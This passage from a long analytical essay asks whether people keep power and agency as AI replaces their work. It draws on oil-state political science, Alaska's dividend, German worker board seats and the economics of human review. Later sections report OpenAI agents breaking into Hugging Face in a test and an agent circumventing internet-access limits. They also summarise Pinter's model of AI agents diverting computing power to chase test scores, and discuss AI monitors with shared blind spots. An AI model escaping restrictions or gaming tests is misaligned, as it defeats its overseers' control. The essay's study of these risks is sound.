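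These are real gains, measured at work or on work-like tasks. But the study of support agents measured how much they got done, and an agent who closes more cases may have no more say over refunds, targets or her own hours. If software can pass on what the best agents know, the employer also depends less on those agents. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect managers to lose bargaining power in the same way.

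Other studies found that people did less of the thinking. Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those who used a language model. Most of those users could not quote from the essay they had just handed in, and when they later had to write unaided, they did worse than people who had never used the tool. The experiment was small and short, and neuroscientists dispute whether weaker connectivity means impaired thinking. It is also not very surprising that people could not remember essays they had barely written. Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an AI model significantly shifted people's own opinions, which bears more directly on agency.

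*Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of lost agency in people's real conversations with AI. In *Literature Review*, the blogger jeybird248 takes its results as a sign that people increasingly hand over moral judgements as well as mental work, and suspects they do so out of fear. Someone who is afraid of sending an embarrassing message or hurting her chances of getting a job may treat the AI's answer as the safe one. This is one reader's interpretation, but it would explain why people defer most on the decisions that matter most to them.

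A transcript can show a user asking what to do and accepting the answer, but whether she has lost anything depends on what she would have done otherwise. She might have thought it through, asked a friend or copied a stranger's advice from a website. Researchers could test this by giving some people an assistant that decides for them and others one that asks questions first, then comparing how the two groups handle a similar decision alone.

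Boudreaux has settled on something like the second kind of use. He says his agency has in many ways grown with AI, because he can now build apps and simulations he never expected to be able to make. But he writes down his own ideas before asking the model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

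## Do governments keep serving people whose work they do not need?

No government has yet been able to do without its people, so nobody can observe how one would treat them. Governments that live off oil come closest. Kuwait's government can sell oil abroad whether or not its citizens are educated, healthy or employed. Drago and Laine based their forecast of an intelligence curse on such countries. But political scientists have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether oil makes governments less answerable to their people.

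### How oil money can free a government from its people

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) cites economist Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state as one whose resource income comes from foreigners, goes directly to the government and takes only a few people to earn.

Such income could keep a ruler in power in several ways. A government with oil money can avoid taxing its people, and people who pay no tax may care less about how it spends its money. It can buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and keep businesses and civic groups from becoming independent enough to oppose it. It can also pay for a larger army and secret police.

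Oil could hold democracy back even if the ruler did none of this. Countries usually grow rich by moving people into skilled, specialised jobs. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people in such jobs get used to thinking for themselves and have skills that give them bargaining power. An oil boom can raise a country's income without creating many of these jobs. This part of the theory is closest to Kulveit and colleagues' concern, because in it people's influence comes from doing work that others need.

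Ross found a hint that the need for labour matters. Countries that exported more oil and minerals were less democratic, but countries that exported more food and other farm goods, which take far more people to produce, were not. However, farm income also goes mostly to private owners rather than the state, so the comparison cannot show whether the difference comes from who does the work or who gets the money.

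### Comparing countries with one another

Ross used records from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He predicted each country's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 using its oil and mineral exports, its income, its score five years earlier, the size of its Muslim population and whether it belonged to the OECD. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

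The predicted effect was larger in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people discovered a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year for export, Ross's model would predict a loss of 0.93 points over five years if the average income was $800 a year, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He also tested whether low taxes were the cause. When he accounted for how much revenue governments raised from personal and corporate taxes, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent, so low taxes might explain some of it but probably not most.

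This design can show that oil countries were less democratic than other countries of similar income and religion, but it cannot rule out that the difference was due to some lasting trait Ross did not measure. His own results give some reason for concern, because the effect of oil fell by about 60 per cent, though it did not disappear, when he allowed for the Arabian Peninsula being different. He adds in a footnote that the effect was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that removes lasting differences between countries by looking only at changes within each one.

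### Comparing each country with its own past

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, focused on changes within countries, using data from 1800 to 2006. Comparing Venezuela with its own past, for example, removes the effect of anything about the country that never changed, such as its colonial history. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, only 8 tended to be less democratic when they had more resource income, while 19 tended to be more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

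Andersen and Ross (2014) reply in *The Big Oil Change* that an oil country should be compared with similar countries without oil, not only with its own past. Suppose that an oil country's democracy score rises from 30 to 40 out of 100, while similar countries without oil go from 30 to 60. Oil looks harmless or even helpful if we consider only that country's past, but the comparison with other countries suggests that its score would have been 20 points higher without oil. Something like this happened after the mid-1970s, when democracy spread through much of the world but advanced more slowly in oil countries.

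Andersen and Ross also argue that most of the two centuries in the data are irrelevant. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and as late as 1949 only four did. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The yearly chance that a country would become a democracy diverged soon afterwards:

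| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Oil producers |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, an autocracy without oil would have had about a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 22 years, compared with about 29 per cent for one with oil.

These figures alone could reflect other differences between the countries. But Andersen and Ross also reran Haber and Menaldo's calculation, with its fixed effects, and let the effect of oil change around 1980. The effect then turned negative, clearly so from about 1982. The average effect was modest. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score by 1 to 4.7 points out of 100 over five years, depending on when the change began. Andersen and Ross think this understates the effect on autocracies, because the calculation also includes democracies. They acknowledge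 that they cannot prove that the governments' capture of oil profits caused the change.

### What happens when the oil declines

If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries from ten years before their oil production per person peaked until twenty years after. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because democracy was spreading elsewhere too. But the countries also gained about 9 points on a 100-point democracy scale over fifteen years, relative to the general trend among the oil producers in the study. Those that peaked after 1980 gained about 13.

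The timing fits the theory, since democracy scores had followed the trend before the peak and began to rise just after it. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. State violence did not increase in response and declined after about ten years. The method can identify a change that coincides with the peak, but another event at the same time might have caused that change. Oil countries that peaked after 1980 mostly stopped falling further behind countries without oil.

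A different objection is that oil can affect which states survive to be compared. Waldner and Smith (2020) make this argument about the Arabian Peninsula in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*. Of two small, equally undemocratic sheikhdoms, for example, the one with oil might become an independent country while a neighbour absorbs the one without. Researchers who later compared all the world's countries would find only the autocracy with oil, and oil would seem to cause autocracy. In a 2021 book, Smith and Waldner attribute the supposed worldwide curse to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa.

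More studies of the same kind cannot answer this objection, because studies that use the same list of surviving countries can share the same error. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) cites an analysis that combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy, but that analysis may have this problem too. The evidence from declining production is more persuasive here because it comes from following countries that already existed. Ross also argues that bad government is unlikely to be what leads to oil production, since investors avoid badly governed countries, which therefore tend to find and pump less oil than they could.

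The evidence that oil money has helped autocrats survive since about 1980 seems fairly good. The evidence that it harms established democracies is mixed, and Ross cites several studies that found oil money made these democracies more stable. Almost all this research measures how democratic a government is, not whether its people are healthy or well educated.

### Oman: good services and little say

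Some autocrats in oil states look after their people well. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

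Neither ruler needed his people's taxes, so that cannot explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog point to the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar, and he built roads, schools and clinics while his army fought the rebels. When Omanis protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 public jobs.

Omanis have received a lot from their government without much power to demand it. The sultan appoints the government, and political parties are illegal. A citizen who loses a public job or a subsidy cannot vote out the person who took it away. Still, citizenship has tended to protect people in Oman better than being needed at work. Employers need the foreigners who hold most of the country's private-sector jobs, but the government can deport these workers, and they have no claim to the benefits that citizens get.

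### Norway: rules made by an older democracy

Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905, more than sixty years before it found large amounts of oil. It had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government closely. Norwegians could therefore remove a government that misused the money, and no party ever gained the means to stop them through oil.

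Norway's parliament created an oil fund in 1990. The state pays its oil income into the fund, which invests only abroad, so the government does not use it to buy companies that it regulates at home. Under a guideline from 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. They first put this at 4 per cent a year and lowered it to 3 per cent in 2017. The fund now holds more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, and 3 per cent of that is more than $9,000 a year. That money goes into the ordinary budget, and parliament decides how to spend it instead of sending each person a cheque.

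Norway's spending guideline is not in the constitution, and a majority in parliament could abandon it. It has lasted because governments of the left and the right have chosen to keep it. Norway is therefore hard to copy, because another country could adopt the rule quickly but would lack the century of politics behind it. But a long democratic history may not be essential. Timor-Leste is a poor, young country and among the most oil-dependent in the world, yet it has become a democracy. One explanation is that its main parties were committed to democracy and none was strong enough to dominate the others.

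Norway is also a weaker test than it seems, because oil supplies only a minority of the state's revenue. The government still depends on taxes from people at work, and on nurses, teachers and soldiers to run its services. Norway shows that a democracy can handle a lot of money that its people did not earn, but its government has never had to deal with a population whose work was worthless.

### Alaska: a payment that voters could not protect

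Alaska does send its residents cheques. Since 1976 its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues into a permanent fund, whose principal it may only invest. The state began paying a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings in 1982. By law, the dividend pool is half of 21 per cent of the fund's net income over the last five years. If the fund earned $12 billion over that period, the pool would be:

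$12 billion × 21% × ½ = $1.26 billion

Shared among 630,000 residents, this would pay $2,000 each.

In 2016, after a collapse in oil prices left Alaska with a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. Residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the government had to follow the dividend formula. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in 2017. It held that the constitution protects the fund's principal, but that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like other spending, and the governor can veto it.

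The formula is still in law, but politicians have since set the dividend by bargaining over the budget. The lowest payment was $992 in 2020, and the high payment in 2022 included extra help with energy costs. In 2025 the formula would have paid well over $3,000 instead of $1,000. In 2018 voters elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised the full amount, but the legislature would not make the cuts to schools and other services needed to fund it.

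Alaskans therefore lost much of their dividend even though they kept their democracy. The money went to services they also used, so the cut was not simply neglect. But it shows that a formula gives people little protection if an ordinary budget vote can override it. Part of the pressure on the dividend came from Alaska's decision to abolish its personal income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. When oil revenue fell, the state had no personal income tax to raise, so it drew on the fund that paid the dividend.

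The payments do not seem to have made people stop working. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states where employment had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One reason may be that residents spent the money locally, which created enough work for others to offset any reduction. If machines staffed the shops and restaurants, the same spending would create far fewer jobs. A dividend of one or two thousand dollars is also too small to show what people would do with an income they could live on.

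### Votes won by the threat of unrest

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave the vote to people without property in the nineteenth century because they feared revolution. The elites could have promised to spend more on the poor instead, but they could also have broken that promise once the unrest ended. Extending the vote made the promise believable because it let the poor defend their gains after the danger had passed.

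A simple calculation shows why the promise alone would fail. Suppose that ordinary people receive 40 a year and could get 55 a year by revolting, after counting the damage. The elite offers another 20 but will pay it only while people are able to revolt, which is one year in ten. The average under that promise is:

(0.1 × 60) + (0.9 × 40) = 42

People do better by revolting. But if they get the vote and use it to secure the extra 20 every year, they receive 60 and have no reason to revolt.

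Now suppose that automated police reduce the chance of a successful revolt to one in five, and that people who fail end up with 30. The expected result of revolting is:

(0.2 × 55) + (0.8 × 30) = 35

People now do better by accepting 40, and the elite has no reason to offer either money or votes.

*The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on AI and capitalism, makes much the same argument without the numbers. It suggests giving everyone a piece of a cryptographic key that owners would need to command their machines. The author admits not knowing how to make this work, since millions of people acting together would need real power over the machines, but no individual could be allowed the power to bring the country to a halt.

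Iran shows how much even a rich oil state used to depend on people. The Shah spent heavily on his army, but strikes by oil workers in 1978 cut off much of his income, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral. If machines had pumped the oil and carried the weapons, neither the workers nor the soldiers could have withdrawn their help.

Brausmann and Grieg estimate in *Resource Discoveries and the Political Survival of Dictators* that a very large oil or gas discovery reduces an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30 to 50 per cent. In their model, the ruler and the opposition both spend on weapons, and a discovery delays the opposition's attack and makes it less likely to succeed. Automated forces would probably also make rulers harder to overthrow. But opponents could use cheap drones and AI too, so rulers would gain most where they controlled the best machines.

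The threat of revolt may matter less for keeping the vote than for winning it. Historians give other reasons for the spread of voting, including parties that hoped to gain from new voters and governments that needed soldiers for mass wars. Many democracies have kept universal suffrage for generations without facing a serious risk of revolution. Anyone who tried to abolish it would have to get past courts, election officials and the police. They would also need people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. Automating the police and army would remove that protection even in a country where nobody was thinking of revolt.

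### Pensioners as a test of the vote

Pensioners are a more hopeful comparison. Most do no paid work, and the state spends a great deal on their pensions and medical care. Rich countries spend an average of about 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, and the United States pays roughly $1.5 trillion a year in Social Security, mostly to retired people. A government that cared only about its future revenue would spend the money on children instead.

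Retired people vote, which is a large part of why governments keep serving them. About 75 per cent of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with 48 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. In July 2024, soon after a large election victory, Britain's Labour government announced it would withdraw a winter heating payment from about 10 million pensioners. After doing badly in local elections, it restored the payment to most of them within a year, without pensioners having to strike or threaten disorder.

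Retirees had also worked and paid taxes for decades, so the public regarded their pensions as earned. Most voters have a reason to support pensions, because working people have parents who need them and expect to need one themselves. A twenty-year-old who had never been able to find work could not claim to have earned anything. But if everyone in a country lived off the machines, there would be no workers to resent paying for the rest.

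The comparison shows that a government will spend heavily on voters who do no work, even when doing so reduces future revenue. But pensioners have always lived alongside workers whose taxes and cooperation the state needed, so it does not show that elections would remain free if nobody worked.

### What protected people, and where AI differs from oil

Across these cases, people were safest where they could remove a government and had gained that power before the new source of money appeared. A rule about the money helped only if breaking it would hurt a government politically. Norway's guideline has less legal force than the constitutional protection of Alaska's fund, but Norwegian parties have treated it as binding. In autocracies, people did better where the ruler feared them, but their benefits were secure only while that fear lasted.

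These findings give some support to advocates of public ownership, but they also point to a risk. Andersen and Ross date the curse to when governments took control of oil profits from foreign companies. Public ownership of the machines could spread their income widely in a country like Norway, while in an autocracy it could give the ruler enough money to ignore everyone else. Private ownership would avoid that danger, but wealthy owners could use their profits to influence the government.

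Many countries might not collect income from AI, because AI companies, unlike oil fields, can be based abroad. If machines owned by foreign companies replaced a country's workers, its government could lose the taxes those workers paid without gaining the income of a rentier state.

The largest difference is that oil removes a government's need for taxes but leaves people's skills as useful as before. Norwegians can still earn good wages. When oil production declines, an autocrat may also have to turn back to his people for revenue, and the countries that Andersen and colleagues studied became more democratic after production began to fall. Machines that did nearly all work would reduce the value of people's labour as well as the government's need for it, and they have no production peak after which a ruler would have to tax people's work again.

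## Can institutions that keep people in charge survive competition?

Norway could set its own rules for its oil money because no competitor could take the oil away. A hospital, insurer or AI company that keeps people in its decisions usually has competitors that may not do the same, and its customers can switch to them. Its survival depends on how much those people cost, how much they bring in and what the law requires of its competitors.

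### When keeping people pays for itself

Suppose that two insurers use the same software to settle claims. One pays or refuses as soon as the software decides. The other has a person check every decision and change it if she disagrees. Call the extra cost of her check c, and the extra income and savings it brings b. The insurer that employs her can match its rival's prices if:

b ≥ c

If b is smaller than c, the insurer can still survive if a rule charges its rival enough to make up the difference. With a charge of t on each unchecked claim, the condition is:

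t ≥ c − b

The charge could be a tax, a fine or liability for wrong refusals. The government could also require every insurer to employ checkers. The rival would then pay c and gain b like every other insurer, which would close the gap exactly.

Say the software makes 10 mistakes in every 100 claims and each costs the insurer $80 in appeals and lost customers. If the checker catches half of them, she saves $4 a claim. Customers also trust the insurer more and pay an extra $1 a claim. Her pay comes to $3 a claim and the delay costs another $1, so b is $5, c is $4, and the insurer keeps her because she is profitable.

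Better software changes both sides of the calculation. It leaves her fewer mistakes to catch, and the delay costs more because the rival now pays claims within seconds. If her pay and the customers' trust stay the same while the cost of delay rises from $1 to $3 and then $6, the figures for each claim are:

| Mistakes in 100 claims | Benefit b | Cost c | Charge on rivals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
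| 10 | $5.00 | $4.00 | None |
| 5 | $3.00 | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 | $1.80 | $9.00 | $7.20 |

A fixed charge of $3 would protect her job at the second stage but not the third. A requirement to employ checkers would still protect it, but insurers would then spend $9 on a check that prevented 80 cents' worth of mistakes. They would have a strong reason to lobby for repeal, and customers facing higher premiums might support them.

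Real firms have more room than this to keep unprofitable checks, and one with a patent or loyal customers can afford some for years. The benefit of the checks might also rise if people came to value human attention more as it became scarce, as they do with live theatre. But an insurer that sells much the same policy as its competitors can afford few unprofitable checks.

### How early choices become hard to reverse

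The insurer's calculation starts over each year, but many technologies improve as more people use them, so today's choices affect tomorrow's costs. The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In the model, buyers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two technologies. Half naturally prefer one and half the other, but each technology becomes more valuable as more buyers adopt it.

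In a hypothetical market, hospitals choose between a diagnostic system that advises doctors and one that decides alone. Each hospital values the system it prefers at $95,000 more than the other. Every earlier adopter adds $10,000 to a system's value, because the makers fix faults and staff elsewhere learn to use it. Once the autonomous system is ten hospitals ahead, its lead is worth $100,000, so even hospitals that prefer the advisory system choose the autonomous one. Every new buyer then widens the lead. The same happens for the advisory system if it gets ten hospitals ahead first.

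Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability. If the advisory system is ahead by d hospitals, its chance of winning the whole market is:

(d + 10) / 20

With no head start, the advisory system has an even chance of winning the market, which tips on average after 100 hospitals have chosen. A government that persuaded four hospitals to adopt the advisory system at the outset would raise that chance to 70 per cent. If the autonomous system led by ten hospitals, a subsidy of just over $5,000 would still persuade a hospital that preferred the advisory one to choose it. After another 50 hospitals had chosen the autonomous system, the subsidy would have to be more than $505,000.

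The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose that all hospitals initially value the autonomous system at $100,000 and the advisory one at $95,000, but each adoption of the autonomous system raises its value by $10,000, while each adoption of the advisory system raises its value by $20,000. The first hospital buys the autonomous system, and so does every later one. After 50 adoptions it is worth $600,000, while the advisory system would have been worth $1,095,000 if hospitals had chosen it instead. Each hospital still chose sensibly, because none would have gained by being the first to buy the advisory system.

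The hospitals in Arthur's simple model cannot wait, switch systems or expect a supplier to cut its price to win their business, but real hospitals can do all three. The gains from adoption also never run out in that model, and Arthur notes that if they level off, both technologies may keep part of the market. They may also share it if a technology becomes more expensive as it spreads, as hydroelectric power does once engineers have used the best dam sites. Automation could become more expensive in this way if its spread drove up the price of computing.

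Economists also dispute how common harmful lock-in is. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he considered clearly inferior to a later design, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have argued that the evidence for the later design is weak. An article on FindLaw reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching would not cost much. That definition would exclude a country that had closed its medical schools, because reopening them would cost a great deal, even though that cost would be what kept patients who wanted human doctors from getting them.

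The model supports acting early, but that is also when governments know least about which system deserves support. They could reduce the risk of backing the wrong one by paying some hospitals to keep using whichever system was behind. This would cost more than leaving the market alone, but much less than rebuilding a profession.

### Worker seats on German boards

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling warned that if the law gave workers a say in running firms, they would consume their firm's assets and frighten off investors. Germany is a good place to test this prediction because its larger companies must give workers seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives.

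*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020) studies a legal change that required stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 to keep giving workers a third of board seats, but exempted those founded later unless they grew to 500 employees. It compares firms founded shortly before and after that date, and uses limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, as a further comparison. This suits the question of survival well because it compares firms that had to meet the requirement with similar, slightly younger firms that did not.

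Jäger and Schoefer's *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (2026) reports that worker seats on company boards had no detectable effect on wages. The data rule out a rise of more than about 4 per cent, whereas union members in the United States typically earn 10 to 20 per cent more than comparable workers. Investment did not fall, and firms with worker seats used, if anything, slightly more capital. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), which summarised an earlier version of the study, reported a much larger difference of 40 to 50 per cent, but the researchers have since been more cautious. The summary also reported no apparent loss of profit for shareholders, though Jäger and Schoefer still list financial performance among the open questions.

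Results from elsewhere are similar. In 1991, Finland gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Wages then rose slightly and productivity somewhat more. Firms did not stay just below 150 employees to avoid the rule, as they probably would have if it had been expensive. A study of large French firms also found little effect, although French labour relations are more hostile.

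So requiring a firm to give its workers a voice need not hurt it, even when its competitors don't face the same requirement. But this is partly because the requirement transfers little power. Workers with a third of the seats on a board of twelve have four votes against the shareholders' eight. Companies with more than 2,000 employees must give workers half the seats, but the shareholders' side breaks ties. Works councils, which workers can elect in any workplace with at least five employees, have stronger rights over matters such as working hours, monitoring and dismissals. Jäger and Schoefer's estimates do not measure what a firm would lose if its workers could stop it from automating.

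These rights also depend on headcount. If a German company founded today cut its workforce from 600 to 400 through automation, it would no longer have to give workers any board seats. A law meant to preserve human influence in highly automated firms would need to base voting rights on something other than employment, such as being a customer or living nearby.

### What AI developers have promised

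AI developers face the same pressure that their machines create for others. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and from 2019 it limited what investors in its commercial arm could earn. Companies without a limit could offer investors more. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

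The restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025 was a compromise. Investors received ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware, the Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. The Foundation still has formal power, but it now has a great deal to lose by using it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (September 2026) that the company was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which would make a 26 per cent stake worth about $364 billion.

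Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It still halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities in August and paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A company may therefore accept a short pause after something has gone wrong, but this is weak evidence that it would accept a long one while rivals caught up.

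Calls for restraint grew after July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

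By early October the companies had not announced a common limit on their pace. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced one on 30 September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Those decisions were expensive, but they followed OpenAI's own failures and did not depend on any agreement with its rivals.

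On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. By early October, its main result was that Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

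A company that broke the accord would suffer some embarrassment, so t is small but not zero. This may be enough to make companies hire auditors, whose fees are trivial compared with the cost of training a leading model. It would not be enough to make a company give up six months of progress, but the accord does not ask for that.

### Rules that bind competitors too

Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, and California bans employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. A company must obey these laws even if a competitor stops complying. If an audit costs every developer in a market $5 million, none gains an advantage by skipping it as long as the penalty is larger than $5 million and sufficiently likely.

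An audit law and a firing ban protect human control in different ways. Auditors can discover that a company has ignored its own safety rules, and publicity or a regulator may then force it to change. But the company still makes the decisions, and it may have handed many of them to machines. California's ban keeps a person involved in one kind of decision, firing, where a mistake can take away someone's livelihood.

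That person may do very little, however. Suppose a serious review of a dismissal takes two hours and the reviewer earns $60 an hour. An employer that dismisses 1,000 people a year would spend $120,000 on reviews. If the reviewer spent one minute on each case and approved whatever the software proposed, the employer would spend $1,000. Competition would push employers towards the one-minute review, so a ban on decisions by AI alone needs a test of whether the reviewer is actually deciding. Regulators could plant errors and check whether the reviewer catches them, as a hospital could with its doctors.

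Another gap in the ban is that it helps only people who already have jobs. An employer can avoid it by never hiring anyone, and a strict rule on dismissals could even make software slightly more attractive than staff. This is a small concern while the review costs $120, but a larger one for rules that make employing people much more expensive.

Such rules also need political support. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill that contained a similar ban. Employers had opposed the bill, worried about much the same cost that would have pushed them to automate without the ban.

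### Why firms pay too little for human checks

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a broader reason to expect the one-minute review. They think machines will make most work cheap long before people can check it cheaply. A person can judge a picture in seconds, but a company may need years to learn whether a business strategy was sound. In their model, the cost of a check is:

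wage × time until the result is clear ÷ checkers' experience

If the wage is $100 an hour, the time is five hours and experience is 5 on the model's scale, a check costs $100. A firm willing to spend $120 will pay for it.

Checkers get their experience from routine work, which machines take over first. Training in simulations can replace some of it. The stock of experience settles at:

(time on routine work + time in simulations) ÷ rate at which experience fades

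Suppose people spend 40 per cent of their time on routine work and 10 per cent in simulations, and their experience fades by 10 per cent a year. Their stock of experience is then 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. If machines take over three-quarters of the routine work, the stock falls to 2 and the same check costs $250. The firm stops checking but keeps using the machine. Better machines can therefore raise c even if nobody's wage goes up.

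Firms would spend too little on checks even without this loss of experience. A firm pays the full cost of checking, but other people bear much of the harm when an unchecked system fails. Suppose each hour of checking prevents $1,000 of harm, and the first hour costs $100, the second $200 and so on, because good checkers are scarce. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, it would buy ten hours. If it had to pay for a fifth, it would buy two, and if it never had to pay, it would buy none.

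Firms could try to save money by having one AI system check another. Suppose the checker normally catches 90 of every 100 mistakes. If 60 of the 100 come from a blind spot that both systems share, the checker misses all of those and four of the other 40, so 64 get through. The firm might not notice, because it can be hard to test for mistakes that nobody has thought of.

Catalini and colleagues want governments to make firms liable for such harm and sometimes require them to carry insurance. Suppliers would then compete partly on their ability to guarantee results, and customers could start paying for human checks. Insurers would first need reliable records of past accidents to set their prices. Some disasters might also be too large for any private insurer to cover, and a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

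The paper only sketches several of these results and leaves the full derivations for later. Its forecast of a general loss of expertise is speculative, since simulations might train people better than routine work does. The argument about liability is much less speculative, because it is the usual economic case for making polluters pay and applies whenever a firm can leave others to bear part of the damage it causes.

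### When prices restrain AI that diverts resources

A firm might skip human checks and rely on the market to keep its machines on task. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines when this would work. The paper models AI agents that can divert computing power from their owners' work to an unauthorised task. For example, a programming agent might pursue a high score on a test instead of writing software that works.

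The agent in the model cares about both the firm's profit and its own score. It diverts computing power up to the point where:

share of profit people expect to keep × profit from one more unit of useful work = gain in score from one more unit of diversion

Price changes discourage diversion. If agents everywhere divert more computing power, less is left for useful work. With less useful computing, firms want fewer workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful computing earns more profit. This gives an agent that cares about profit a stronger reason to return to useful work.

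Shared risk has the opposite effect, because in the model diversion raises the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Owners then expect to keep less of their profit, while the agent still gets its score. So the more other agents divert, the less each agent gains from useful work.

In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster would destroy 99 per cent of output, and the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3 per cent of computing power or about 87 per cent. His formulas give these values:

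| | 3% diverted | 87% diverted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Share of profit people expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Expected profit from that unit | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Useful work becomes five times as profitable when most computing power has gone elsewhere, as the argument from prices predicts. But people can expect to keep so little of the profit that the agent has hardly any reason to do the work.

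Each firm also ignores the risk that its machines add for everyone else, so firms can install too much AI. In another example with a single industry, the best amount of AI is about 14 per cent below what the market chooses. With two industries, the result can reverse. Expanding AI in the first can make the second's product scarcer and more valuable, which draws the second industry's agents back to useful work. A tax on AI in the first industry could then do harm.

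Pinter partly disagrees with Catalini and colleagues about checks. He finds that without shared risk, firms may spend slightly too much on controlling their agents, because when all of them do so, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. With shared risk, they may spend too much or too little. But in his model, moving some money from new AI capacity to checks makes people better off. The case for compulsory checks therefore depends mainly on harm that spreads beyond the firm, which is also the main concern of Catalini and colleagues.

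Nobody has measured how large these effects are. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible figures and got twelve sets of answers. Their central estimates imply that agents would divert between 1 and 7 per cent of computing power, and that the chance of a common disaster is about 1 per cent or less. In two of the worst cases the models described, the implied chance is about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory, and the low central estimates should not reassure anyone, because they are opinions from the kind of system whose reliability is in question.

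Even where prices work, they keep the agents working for the firms' owners, which does not by itself keep people in charge. Pinter shows this by letting AI take over more tasks, so that labour's share of income falls from 65 to 55 per cent. Diversion drops from 11.4 to 6.6 per cent of computing power and output rises by 5 per cent, but wages fall by 11 per cent. The mechanism also needs agents that pursue profit, because an agent that pursued only its score would not respond to prices.

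### Whether countries have to act together

Catalini and colleagues support David Duvenaud's case for worldwide coordination with a simple model of two rival countries. Each country measures its security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Caution slows a country's progress and so makes it less secure, which leads both to race.

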